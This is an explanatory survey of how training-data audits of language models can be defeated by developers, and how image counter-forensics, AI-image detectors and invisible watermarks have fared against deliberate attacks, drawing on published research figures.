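# Training data audits when the developer tries to defeat them

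## What a training data audit tests and how a developer can interfere

A training data audit tests a claim about which data a developer used to train a machine learning model. In most recent disputes the model is a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers rarely publish a full list of that text, so outsiders have to rely on the finished model's behaviour or on whatever records the developer provides. Researchers have mostly developed their audit methods on models whose developers did not interfere. A developer facing a copyright claim has reasons to interfere, and it has many opportunities because it controls the data, the training and the public service.

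O'Reilly Media, which publishes books for programmers, is a typical case. It keeps most of its text behind a paywall and had no licensing agreement with OpenAI, but a pirate library held copies of its books. For *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) borrowed 34 of the books and tested OpenAI's models on them. (Tim O'Reilly, the second author, is the publisher's chief executive.) Each question showed one real paragraph beside three machine-written paraphrases and asked which was the original. GPT-4o picked correctly 78% of the time even on books published after its training data ended, so a high score alone was weak evidence that a book was in the training data. The study therefore compared scores on older and newer books, and on paywalled text GPT-4o did better on the older ones.

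The study does not call this proof. Quotations elsewhere on the web, or passages that users pasted into chats, could explain some of the familiarity. The study also had only five newer books for comparison, and two of them had been partly online before the cutoff.

A dispute over training data involves a data owner who wants to show that the data was used, a developer who denies it or says nothing, and a court or regulator that decides. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) calls them the victim, suspect and arbiter, while *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) uses prosecutor, accused and judge. The second paper lists protecting proprietary datasets and meeting privacy and contractual obligations among the developer's aims, as well as limiting legal exposure.

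### Inclusion, exclusion and completeness

The publisher suspects that the developer trained on its data, which is an inclusion claim. To prove it, the publisher has to show behaviour that would be very unlikely from a model that had never trained on those data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain why this is difficult. They imagine a developer who has collected the disputed book and tosses a coin to decide whether to drop it before training. Estimating how often a test would give a false positive for this developer requires many models trained after the book was dropped, and nobody outside the company can train even one such model at the scale of ChatGPT.

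Substitute comparison texts give misleading results. Books published later differ in subject and style. Unpublished drafts, which look like a fairer comparison, have had no effect on the rest of the web, unlike a published book. Suppose a developer carefully removed the Harry Potter novels from its data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to another name Rowling might have picked, because the name appears in reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia pages. Zhang and colleagues accept only a few kinds of evidence as sound: marks that the owner chose at random, watermarked text, and long verbatim passages that the model reproduces, the kind the New York Times presented against OpenAI.

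An exclusion claim is a claim that the developer did not use certain data. A developer may make one in its own defence, and a bank may want one before buying a model. A test that looks for use and finds none does not establish the claim, since the test may be too weak to detect use. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test for non-use. Two models that have never trained on a set of documents tend to rank them by difficulty in a similar order, and training one model on the documents makes the rankings much less similar. With small open models and Wikipedia text, the rank correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.25 after one of the pair trained on the text. The test needs a comparison model that certainly never trained on the documents, and token probabilities that the developer has not tampered with.

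A more basic difficulty with verifying exclusion is that training with or without a given item might produce the same model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) examines this possibility. When it occurs, inspecting the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) cannot show whether the item was used.

A developer who declares a dataset complete is claiming that the model was trained on nothing else. Behavioural tests are of little use for checking this claim, because an auditor cannot test for data that nobody has named. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer hand over a training record: the data, the code and the intermediate models saved during training. The auditor then has to confirm that this record could have produced the model, and that the developer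 could not have found a second valid record naming different data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that if the second condition fails, the developer would seem both to have used and not to have used the items on which the records differ. Choi and colleagues also concede that any check that uses much less computation than repeating the whole training run will almost certainly miss a few omitted items, such as 34 books missing from a record that correctly lists a million others.

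### What the auditor gets to see

An ordinary customer sees only a model's answers, but can still quiz the model or ask it to continue a passage and compare its wording with the original. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses only a model's text output, and reports that newer models such as GPT-4o resist the method better than older ones.

Most published tests also need token probabilities. Some commercial services expose part of this data. OpenAI, for example, returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens when Rosenblat and colleagues ran their quiz. Maini and colleagues expect an arbiter with legal authority to obtain more than a customer can. Auditors who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, which bypasses the developer's servers and any filter on them.

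Training records let an auditor test the most. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a scheme in which software signs a log of every training step and a checker replays some steps at random. If the developer discloses the training data and procedure, the checker can test whether an item was used in training. If the developer discloses only the weights, the checker can still test whether evaluation data was kept out of training. Neither check is possible with public query access alone.

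A developer can also tailor the data or model to pass if it learns the audit questions before either is final. The remedy is a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that makes later changes to the data or model detectable without revealing either. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reviewed nine earlier protocols with formal security guarantees and found that most either did not say when the developer sees the audit data or accepted the developer's data or model without verifying it.

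### How the tests work, and how to read their scores

Membership inference is a way of estimating whether an item was in a model's training set from the model's behaviour on that item. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) set out the basic form, which uses only the model's predictions. For language models the usual signal is loss, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The loss on a passage is the average over its tokens.

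Training makes many small adjustments to a model's weights to lower its loss on the text at hand. Text the developer used should therefore have a somewhat lower loss than comparable text it did not use, and the simplest test flags everything below a threshold. However, loss depends far more on the text itself than on whether the model trained on it, so a predictable sentence gets a low loss even if the developer never used it. Choi and colleagues also found that the reduction in loss from training on an item peaks just after the model trains on it and declines as training continues.

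Researchers usually summarise a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random item used in training above a random unused one; 0.5 is guessing. For GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly text, the AUC was 0.82, meaning that a random older book had a higher quiz score than a random newer one 82% of the time. The 19 older books and five newer ones make only 95 such pairs, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.96. The AUC for individual paragraphs was 0.64.

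False alarms matter more to an accuser than the AUC, which measures how often the test ranks a used item above an unused one. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unused items that the test wrongly flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of used items that it catches. At an FPR of 1%, a search through 10,000 unused documents produces about 100 false accusations. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss test under clean conditions, with used text from before one point in a shuffled training run and unused text from after it. The AUC was about 0.51, and at 1% FPR the test caught about 0.7% of the used items, which is no better than flagging at random.

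Earlier tests looked more accurate largely because of flawed comparisons. Wang and colleagues note that on one popular benchmark, a simple word-count classifier with no access to the model reached a TPR of 94.7% at 5% FPR, because the articles used in training were years older than the unused ones. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a much stronger test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training over 4,000 models of their own for comparison, but the AUC still stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Real audits also lack items known to be used and unused, and *RepoMark* (2025) points out that without them the auditor has no guarantee about the error rate.

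A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if only luck is at work. Rosenblat and colleagues shuffled the labels "older" and "newer" among the books 5,000 times, and 1.4% of the shuffles matched or beat the observed 0.82, so p = 0.014. This does not mean there is a 1.4% chance that OpenAI did not train on the books. Shuffling accounts only for luck, so any other difference between older and newer books could also produce a small p-value.

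Dataset inference pools weak signals over many items. Suppose 50% of unused passages and 53% of used ones score above some cutoff. A single passage is almost no evidence, but over 10,000 independent passages the expected counts are 5,000 and 5,300, and chance typically moves the count by only about 50. Maini and colleagues needed 1,000 text sequences to separate used from unused parts of the Pile, a public text collection, at p < 0.1, with no false positives. That threshold is lenient, since it allows one false accusation in ten. The method also needs unused text of the same kind, so the problem with drafts applies here too. Pooling does not work on every kind of text. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) reports a dataset-level test that reached an AUC of 0.94 on scientific papers from arXiv but 0.50, no better than chance, on code from GitHub.

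A planted mark avoids the need for comparison text. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model, the publisher ranks the true number by loss among all the numbers it could have drawn. If the developer never trained on the article, the true number is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so the FPR is at most *k*/*N*, where *k* is the rank cutoff the publisher sets and *N* is the number of possibilities. Requiring a rank in the top 1,000 out of a billion gives an FPR of at most one in a million. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the training set, but it must add the number before publication, so the method can't be used for books already on sale.

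Tests can also produce false attribution, which is evidence that a model was trained on data that was not in its training set. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag items that were not used in training but closely resemble items that were. An accused developer can demonstrate this in court and damage the auditor's credibility without changing the model.

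### Where a developer can interfere

An evasion is anything a developer does to make an audit miss data the developer used. *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts evasions by whether they come before, during or after training. The same timeline can extend to the moment when the model answers a customer.

Before training, the developer can remove repeated copies from the data (deduplication). This weakens the loss signal, because each repeat further lowers the loss on a text. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of a dataset instead of once on all of it, the AUC of their test rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Ordinary deduplication may have a much smaller effect. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found only marginally better scores on models trained without it. The developer can also train on a paraphrased version of the data,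 a practice known as data laundering, which weakens every test that relies on the original wording. Ertan and colleagues found that this sharply degrades leading membership tests.

During training, the developer can add random noise to the updates. Differential privacy controls this noise to limit how much any single item changes the model, which shrinks the gap in loss between items used in training and items that weren't. The developer can also train a new model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. The released model may then never be trained on the original text, which weakens signals tied to exact wording.

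After training, a developer can use unlearning to make the model behave as if it had not seen certain data. This weakens the loss signal on the disputed items. Researchers use membership inference to check whether unlearning has worked, so successful deletion and successful evasion can give the same test result. At serving time, an output filter can block or change answers that match protected text. This weakens verbatim extraction as evidence but leaves the weights unchanged.

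Nearly all of these techniques are also normal engineering practice. Maini and colleagues note that many developers deduplicate to save computing time, improve the model and reduce privacy leaks. Differential privacy protects the people whose records are in the data. Some developers deliberately train on machine-written text, and distillation is a standard way to get a smaller, cheaper model. Unlearning can help meet a person's request to have their data deleted, and a filter that stops a model from reciting a novel presumably serves the novelist's interests.

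The presence of one of these steps does not show that the developer intended to defeat an audit, though the step weakens the audit just as much when the motive is innocent. Evidence of intent has to come from when the developer adopted the step, which data it covered, and what its staff wrote about it at the time. Rewriting a single publisher's archive a month after the publisher's lawyers get in touch is stronger evidence of intent than routinely deduplicating an entire corpus.

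## How image forensics fared against deliberate concealment

Image forensics tries to establish which camera took a digital picture and whether anyone edited it afterwards. The investigator usually has only the finished file, while the suspect controlled everything that happened to it earlier. An outsider auditing a model is in much the same position. Researchers have been devising attacks on image forensics tests for many years, and they call such deliberate attempts to mislead a forensic analysis counter-forensics or anti-forensics.

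In *Can We Trust Digital Image Forensics?* (2007), Gloe, Kirchner, Winkler and Böhme altered pictures from one Canon camera until a test attributed them to a different one. Many forensic tests of the time came from researchers who had not considered deliberate attempts to fool the tests. Böhme and Kirchner later surveyed the known attacks and proposed a vocabulary for them in *Counter-Forensics* (2012). They thought investigators could not simply keep their methods secret, because a conviction in a public court has to withstand scrutiny by independent experts, who would learn the technique and might leak it.

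### Kinds of attack

In Böhme and Kirchner's definition, an attack succeeds if it changes the test's verdict under two conditions. The picture must keep its meaning, and the attacker must be able to find the alteration with a realistic amount of computation. An attack is perfect if the altered fakes follow exactly the same probability distribution as genuine pictures, since no test could then do better than guessing. The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

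D = Σ P₀(I) log [P₀(I) / P₁(I)],

where P₀(I) and P₁(I) are the probabilities of picture I among genuine pictures and among altered fakes, and the sum runs over all possible pictures. D is zero only when the distributions match. Nobody can compute it for real photographs, because nobody knows how probable each possible photograph is. Investigators and counterfeiters both work with simplified models of what a natural picture looks like, and the contest is over who has the better model.

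A forensic test is robust if it stays reliable under ordinary processing, such as shrinking a picture for a web page, and secure if it stays reliable against someone who is deliberately hiding a manipulation. A counterfeiter needs very little expertise to exploit weak robustness, because heavy JPEG compression wipes out many faint traces and looks innocent. Attacking a test's security requires knowing which statistics the investigator checks. Robustness is necessary for security but doesn't guarantee it. When Böhme and Kirchner wrote, most researchers reported only how their tests held up as JPEG quality fell, which measures average performance rather than the worst case.

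What counts as ordinary processing depends on what is claimed about the image. Böhme and Kirchner imagine a judge ruling on a traffic accident. The judge may accept compressed photographs that a driver emailed to an insurer, because people routinely compress pictures before sending them. But if the driver claims the files are untouched originals, signs of compression become evidence against the driver.

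Attacks also differ in when they happen. A post-processing attack removes the traces of a manipulation afterward, while an integrated attack replaces the editing step with a version that never leaves them. Contrast adjustment, for example, maps each whole-number brightness value to a new one and rounds, so some output values receive no pixels and others receive twice their share. This leaves gaps and peaks in the picture's histogram. Cao and colleagues (2010) built an integrated attack that adds a little noise during the adjustment, before the rounding. A detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% on 693 natural pictures caught every ordinary adjustment but few of the disguised ones, and at an FPR of 5% it caught none of the disguised ones. An investigator might need an FPR below 1%. The noise can also be added afterward, as a post-processing attack, but this damages the picture slightly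 more because the values have already been rounded.

Cao's attack is targeted, meaning that it exploits a weakness in one known test, so a different test might catch it. A universal attack aims to fool tests that the counterfeiter has never seen. Heavy compression comes close, but the counterfeiter can then no longer pass the picture off as an untouched original. Applying every known targeted attack in turn doesn't produce a universal attack either, because each one disturbs the statistics that another has repaired.

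### Hiding JPEG compression

The driver in the accident case might want to hide that a file had ever been a JPEG. A JPEG encoder cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, which describe how brightness varies across the block, from broad gradients to fine detail. It divides each coefficient *y* by a step size *q* and stores the result rounded to a whole number. A larger step makes the file smaller but the picture worse. The decoder multiplies by *q* again, so it recovers *q* · round(*y*/*q*) instead of *y*. With *q* = 10, a coefficient of 23 comes back as 20, and 27 comes back as 30.

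In a picture that has never been compressed, the histogram of one of these coefficients is a smooth hump around zero. After compression with *q* = 10, the values cluster near −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 and so on, with gaps between them. The decoder rounds pixel values to whole numbers, which spreads the clusters slightly, but typically not enough to close the gaps, even when *q* is 2. An investigator can test a claim that a file was never compressed by recomputing the coefficients and looking for the gaps.

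Stamm and Liu removed this trace with a post-processing attack that needs only the picture. The attack adds random noise to the coefficients to spread them over the gaps, giving the histogram roughly the shape it would have had without compression. In their first test, on 244 pictures, an established detector detected past compression in 4% of the treated pictures at JPEG quality 90, 7% at quality 70 and 18% at quality 50.

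These figures lack a baseline because, as Böhme and Kirchner point out, the original publication gives neither the detection rate for untreated JPEGs, which they expect to be close to 100%, nor the false positive rate. If the detector also flags 4% of pictures that were never compressed, then the concealment at quality 90 completely defeated that detector. The damage to the pictures is also uncertain, since the publication reports the loss of image quality for only one example.

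The added noise left its own trace. The attack repairs each coefficient's histogram separately, and a picture with plausible histograms can still be grainier than a natural photograph. Lai and Böhme, in *Countering Counter-Forensics* (2011), and Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro, in *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics* (2013), both worked on detecting the attack. Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari (2024), in *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics*, list results for several such detectors. One recompresses the suspect picture at several quality settings and measures the noise each time, with 97% accuracy. Another examines coefficients that the added noise doesn't change, and reaches 93%. Methods based on noise estimation and game theory exceed 99%. Li, Luo and Huang (2012) also reported about 99%, on one image set.

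Fan and colleagues later improved the disguise, so that treated pictures looked better and were harder to detect. Other researchers have since trained neural networks to hide compression.

JPEG compression also leaves faint edges where the blocks meet. Stamm and Liu's group hid these by smoothing the image and adding noise, which defeated one measure of blockiness except at extreme compression. Böhme and Kirchner were cautious about the result because a similar approach had failed in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The designers of one steganographic method had suppressed a specific measure of blockiness, but analysts could easily detect the hidden messages with a different measure.

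Other traces have similar histories. After Cao's group hid the traces that contrast adjustment leaves in the histogram, researchers found that statistics on pairs of pixels still revealed it. Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari report that a later attack weakened both the old test and the new one. Resizing or rotating a picture leaves regular dependencies between neighbouring pixels. Kirchner and Böhme (2008) published an attack that breaks up these dependencies. In experiments on up to 200 pictures, investigators could still detect the processing in 10–20% of cases at a false positive rate of 1%. Kirchner and Böhme suspected that their attack might also leave new traces, and others later found some.

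### Forging a camera's fingerprint

A counterfeiter can hide an edit just by removing traces, but has to add traces to make a picture look as if it came from a particular camera.

Camera identification relies on flaws in the sensor. Manufacturing makes some pixels slightly more sensitive to light than others, and this pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity, differs from sensor to sensor and appears in the pictures each one takes. To extract it, an investigator smooths a picture and subtracts the smoothed version from the original, which leaves the noise. Averaging this noise over many pictures from one camera cancels most of what is specific to each picture and leaves an estimate of the camera's fingerprint. The investigator then measures how strongly the noise in a disputed picture correlates with that fingerprint.

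Sensor fingerprinting works well on high-quality pictures. Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari describe a test on more than a million pictures from 150 camera models, in which including several cameras of the same model did not raise the error rates. They also list sensor fingerprints as admissible in legal proceedings. But accuracy falls as picture quality falls, and one study they cite concluded that the method was not viable for pictures shared on social media.

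Gloe and colleagues attacked an early version of this test. They needed the original camera, a Canon S70, to measure its fingerprint precisely enough to remove it. Removing it from 350 pictures lowered their correlation with the S70's fingerprint almost to the level of pictures from unrelated devices. They then inserted the fingerprint of a Canon S45, and the altered pictures correlated strongly with it, as genuine S45 pictures do. The scores of the altered and genuine pictures still differed somewhat in their spread, but Böhme and Kirchner doubt that an investigator with only a couple of pictures could use the difference. Other groups replicated the attack, including on phone cameras. As of 2012, though, Böhme and Kirchner knew of no version of the attack adapted to the newer statistic that had replaced simple correlation.

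A counterfeiter who replaces a picture's camera fingerprint with another camera's falsely attributes the picture to that camera and can incriminate its owner. Inserting the new fingerprint without removing the old one is riskier for the counterfeiter, because a thorough investigator would notice that the picture matches two cameras.

Someone who wants to frame a photographer often has no access to the photographer's camera and must estimate its fingerprint from published pictures. In *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen (2010) used this reliance on published pictures to design a defence called the triangle test. An average over the published pictures contains the camera's fingerprint plus a small remnant of the noise peculiar to each picture. A picture forged with this estimate inherits the remnants, so its noise resembles theirs more closely than the noise of a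 genuine picture from the same camera would.

The test compares three correlations, the sides of the triangle: the disputed picture with the camera's fingerprint, a published picture with the fingerprint, and the noise in the two pictures with each other. If the pictures share only the fingerprint, and the investigator has a good estimate of it, the third correlation should be about the product of the first two. For example, if each picture has a correlation of 0.2 with the fingerprint, their noise should correlate at about 0.04. A value well above that suggests that the counterfeiter used the published picture.

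The investigator needs at least some of the same pictures that the counterfeiter used. Each picture also leaves a weaker trace in the forgery if the counterfeiter averaged over many of them. If the counterfeiter had the camera itself, or pictures that nobody else has seen, the investigator has nothing to compare the forgery with.

Forged traces can also be too regular. Most camera sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. This leaves a periodic pattern that editing disturbs. Kirchner and Böhme (2009) restored the pattern in 1,000 manipulated pictures, and a detector accepted all of them. But the restored pictures tended to score higher than untouched ones, most likely because a real camera continues processing the picture after filling in the colours. Comparing the scores, rather than only checking whether each picture passed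 the threshold, would have given an investigator grounds for suspicion.

### Keeping part of the test secret

In 2012 Böhme and Kirchner were somewhat reassured that nobody had published an attack on forensic tests based on machine learning. Such attacks soon appeared. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to recognise two manipulations: median filtering, which smooths a picture, and adaptive histogram equalisation, which boosts local contrast. Each classifier used 686 statistics about the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the classifiers made no errors on 600 test pictures. The researchers then attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked, and every attack succeeded with only slight changes to the pixels.

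The defence is to train the classifier on a random subset of the 686 statistics and keep the choice secret. The attacker knows everything else, including the training pictures and the full list of statistics, but can't submit pictures to the detector to see its verdict. The obvious plan is to attack a copy of the classifier that uses all 686. An attacker who wants to change the picture as little as possible changes it just enough to fool that copy, and the change is spread over all the statistics. A classifier that uses only a few of them registers only part of the change, and that part may not push the picture towards the wrong verdict.

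When the classifier used 20 statistics, attacks on the pixels succeeded in 36–55% of cases for histogram equalisation and 29–59% for median filtering, depending on how far past the classifier's decision boundary the attacker pushed the copy. Without an attack, the classifier missed 1.3% of the equalised pictures and none of the filtered ones, so the defence did little harm to ordinary detection. Chen and colleagues summarise the result as a fall in attack success from nearly 100% to less than 40%, which fits the weaker attacks at this setting but not the stronger ones.

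An attacker who anticipates the defence can target the average of 50 or 100 classifiers, each trained on its own random subset. In tests, this did about as well as attacking the full classifier, except for median filtering, where it did worse. The tests covered only an attacker who can alter the statistics directly, which is easier than altering pixels to produce the same effect.

Chen and colleagues suggest that even a success rate near 0.4 could deter someone for whom failure would have serious consequences. It would be less likely to deter someone who can make many attempts and loses little when one fails. The approach also depends on the attacker being unable to query the detector, since repeated verdicts would gradually reveal which statistics it uses. But it avoids the difficulty with secret methods, because an investigator can publish the method in full, keep only the random choice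 secret, and make a new choice for the next case.

### Known attacks and unknown ones

Unlike most countermeasures, randomisation doesn't require the investigator to know which attack the opponent has used. Schneider, Ramming and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 123 papers on anti-forensics from 2004 to 2024, across all of digital forensics, and found that most countermeasures were reactive, looking for traces of attacks that had already been described. Only 16 of the papers dealt with multimedia, and the review leaves out deepfakes, so it is a small sample of image forensics. More papers concentrated on countermeasures (57) than on attacks (36), and 30 covered both, but the reviewers could not say whether the defensive papers cover all the known attacks.

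Most countermeasures in image forensics address one kind of concealment. Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari describe a single technique that handles disguised JPEG compression, median filtering, resampling and histogram changes together, which they call unique for that reason. An investigator who doesn't know what the opponent did has to run many separate tests, and each adds false alarms. Popescu and Farid, early researchers in the field, conjectured that evading all the tests at once would become increasingly hard as their number grew. Böhme and Kirchner found this plausible but said researchers still had to measure how much harder it gets. Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari cite one study that got good results by combining several tools to detect spliced images.

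Chen and colleagues describe attacks and countermeasures as a loop whose outcome is hard to foresee, although Barni and Tondi have modelled versions of it as a game whose winner can sometimes be predicted. Outside such models, the evidence is mostly experimental. In Schneider and colleagues' sample, 93 of the 123 papers relied on experiments. Researchers had written software for 45 papers but released it publicly for only 15, which makes it hard for others to try new attacks on old tests.

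In the image experiments, researchers generally made the fakes themselves and knew which attack to expect. Convincing fakes take slow manual work, so the usual collections contain mostly simple ones, in which someone copied a patch from one place to another and made little effort to hide the join. The detection rates apply to these simple fakes and to published attacks. They can't be used to estimate how often real counterfeiters succeed, because a fake that passes every test is recorded as genuine.

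## How AI-image detectors, watermarks and signed photographs fared under attack

An image generator can produce a convincing photograph of something that never happened, without a camera or any editing that an investigator could trace. Researchers have trained neural networks to tell generated pictures from photographs. Companies that run generators can put an invisible watermark in every picture, and camera makers can have a camera sign each picture as it takes it. Attacks on these three defences have had quite different results.

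### Learned detectors

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a detector that looked unusually good at the time. Another group had trained it on 720,000 pictures, half of them photographs and half from a single generator, yet it also recognised fakes from ten other generators. Its AUC for telling fakes from photographs was about 0.95. JPEG compression and blurring barely lowered this figure, but the attacks showed that the detector was not secure against someone trying to evade it.

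An attacker with full access to a network can calculate which small change to each pixel will lower the score most. Changing pixel values by at most one brightness level out of 255 cut the AUC to 0.0005. Altering 1% of the pixels in this way made half of the fakes pass as real. Making half of the real photographs pass as fake required altering just under 7% of the pixels.

Carlini and Farid then tried the attack without any access to the original detector. They trained a cruder detector, with an AUC of 0.85, altered fakes until they fooled it, and ran the same pictures through the original. The original detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22, well below chance, meaning it usually rated a fake as more likely to be genuine than a real photograph. The changes that fooled it tended to line up with the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression. Carlini and Farid suspected, but had not confirmed, that the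 detector had partly learned a quirk in how its training pictures were compressed.

Attacks on forensic networks often transfer less well than this. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks on networks that detect manipulations such as resizing and median filtering. The attacker's network differed from the investigator's in its training pictures, its design or both. Most attacks that nearly always fooled the attacker's network failed on the investigator's, although one attack on a median-filtering detector still worked 82.5% of the time against a different design. Transfer is poor partly because attacks usually make the smallest change that works. The altered picture ends up barely on the wrong side of one network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is slightly different. Attacks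 that distort the picture more transfer better.

How well an attack transfers to other detectors also depends on which edit the attacker wants to hide. In *Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against CNN-based Image Forgery Detectors*, Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues took edited pictures, added noise designed to fool one network, and ran them through three other detectors. The three detectors caught at most about 10% of the pictures with strong blurring, heavy compression or substantial resizing, but two of them still caught over 99% of the pictures with strong median filtering.

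An attack can transfer from one detector to another but not the other way. Rozsa, Zhong and Boult (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning-Based Splice Localization*, attacked tools that mark which part of a picture came from somewhere else. On one set of 180 pictures, changes made to fool one tool, EXIF-SC, lowered the AUC of another, SpliceRadar, from 0.88 to 0.69, as much as a direct attack on SpliceRadar did. Changes made to fool SpliceRadar lowered EXIF-SC's AUC only from 0.98 to 0.97.

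*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a more recent benchmark, helps to explain this unevenness. It tested seven detectors of AI-generated images against attacks that could change pixel values by up to 16 levels out of 255. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the AUC fell to 0.00 for five of the seven and to 0.05 or less for the other two. Attacks made on a single detector transferred mainly to detectors of similar design. Three of the seven use CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and captions, and attacks on any one of these cut the AUC of the other two to 0.20 or less. The same attacks left the AUC of two detectors of an older design at 0.93 or above.

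An attacker can get around this by attacking several designs at once. When Eddoubi and colleagues attacked six of the detectors together and tested the pictures on the seventh, its AUC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on which detector they left out. Random noise of the same size did little harm. The scores somewhat exaggerate a forger's chances, because the researchers also altered the real photographs, and a forger can't alter other people's photographs.

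Newer detectors did better but still performed poorly under attack. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked five detectors that other groups had trained and that had not been used to design the attack. One detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.34 and another's from 0.78 to 0.15. The other three fell from between 0.70 and 0.89 to between 0.56 and 0.67. In a small test of two commercial services on 50 generated pictures, Sightengine detected 33 before the attack and none after it, while Hive detected 30 before and 22 after.

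Most evaluations of detectors still measure robustness to distortions that are not tailored to the detector. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, describe a contest with 185,750 pictures from 42 generators, in which 511 people registered and 20 teams submitted valid final solutions. Half of the test pictures went through one to five distortions, chosen at random from the 36 types used across the contest. A few of these were hostile, including attacks that erase watermarks, but the organisers did not tailor them to each entrant's detector as a determined forger would. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that there is little research on deliberate attacks compared with the number of new detectors. It finds that the known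 weakness to such attacks also affects detectors that need no training and instead check how closely a generative model can reconstruct a picture.

### Invisible watermarks

A company that runs an image generator can add a pattern too faint to see to each output and check for it later. This watermark only has to survive in the picture, whereas a mark planted in training data also has to survive training. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had used its watermark of the same name on more than ten billion images and video frames. A variant offered to partners withstood common changes to pictures better than other published methods.

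Invisibility limits how well a watermark can resist removal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, prove that an attacker can remove invisible marks by adding random noise to a picture and then reconstructing it with a generative model. An invisible mark can move a picture only a short distance, Δ, from its unmarked version. If the attacker adds noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, even a detector that knew the original picture and the exact mark would have to separate two overlapping bell curves whose centres are Δ/σ standard deviations apart. When Δ/σ is 1, the best possible detector with a false-positive rate of 1% catches only about 9% of marked pictures. Reconstruction then cleans up the picture but can't restore the information that the noise destroyed.

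The proof covers marks in the pixels. As an alternative, Zhao and colleagues suggest marks that change what a picture shows, such as the position of a tree. Such a mark can make the picture differ much more from its unmarked version, so the noise needed to hide the difference would also ruin the content.

"Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, tested how well entrants could remove watermarks from pictures. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) reports that entrants received 300 marked pictures in each of two tracks. In one track they knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and in the other they knew neither. The organisers measured how many pictures a detector still flagged at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and combined eight measures of picture quality into a second score. *Watermark Overwriting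 Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an entry that removed one well-known watermark from all 150 of its test pictures. It came fifth out of 65, presumably because the contest also scored picture quality. The winners used generative models to remove several kinds of watermark while keeping picture quality high.

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that adding a new watermark to a picture can also erase or drown out an old one. Whoever added the new watermark can then plausibly claim to have made the picture, even if they didn't.

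There is less evidence on deployed schemes. *MarkNull* (2026) tested watermark removal on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator and used the check built into Google's Gemini assistant to see whether the SynthID watermark remained. The watermark survived one attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. The paper presents this as the first study of removal attacks on a commercial image watermark. With only 20 pictures, even an attack that succeeded on all of them could have a true success rate as low as 86%, at the 95% confidence level.

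Removing a watermark can leave its own trace, as the noise that hid JPEG compression did. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue that a forger wants the picture to pass as ordinary, so removal fails if an investigator can detect it. They trained a separate network to recognise the output of each of six removal methods. With the false positive rate set at about 1%, every network detected at least 99% of the treated pictures.

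They then applied five of the methods to 150 marked pictures each. Only one of the 750 results had lost the mark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped detection.

| Type of removal | Mark gone | Quality acceptable | Removal undetected | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct changes to pixels | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided regeneration | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise and reconstruction | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
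| Changes to the generator's internal representation | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated repainting of small patches | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

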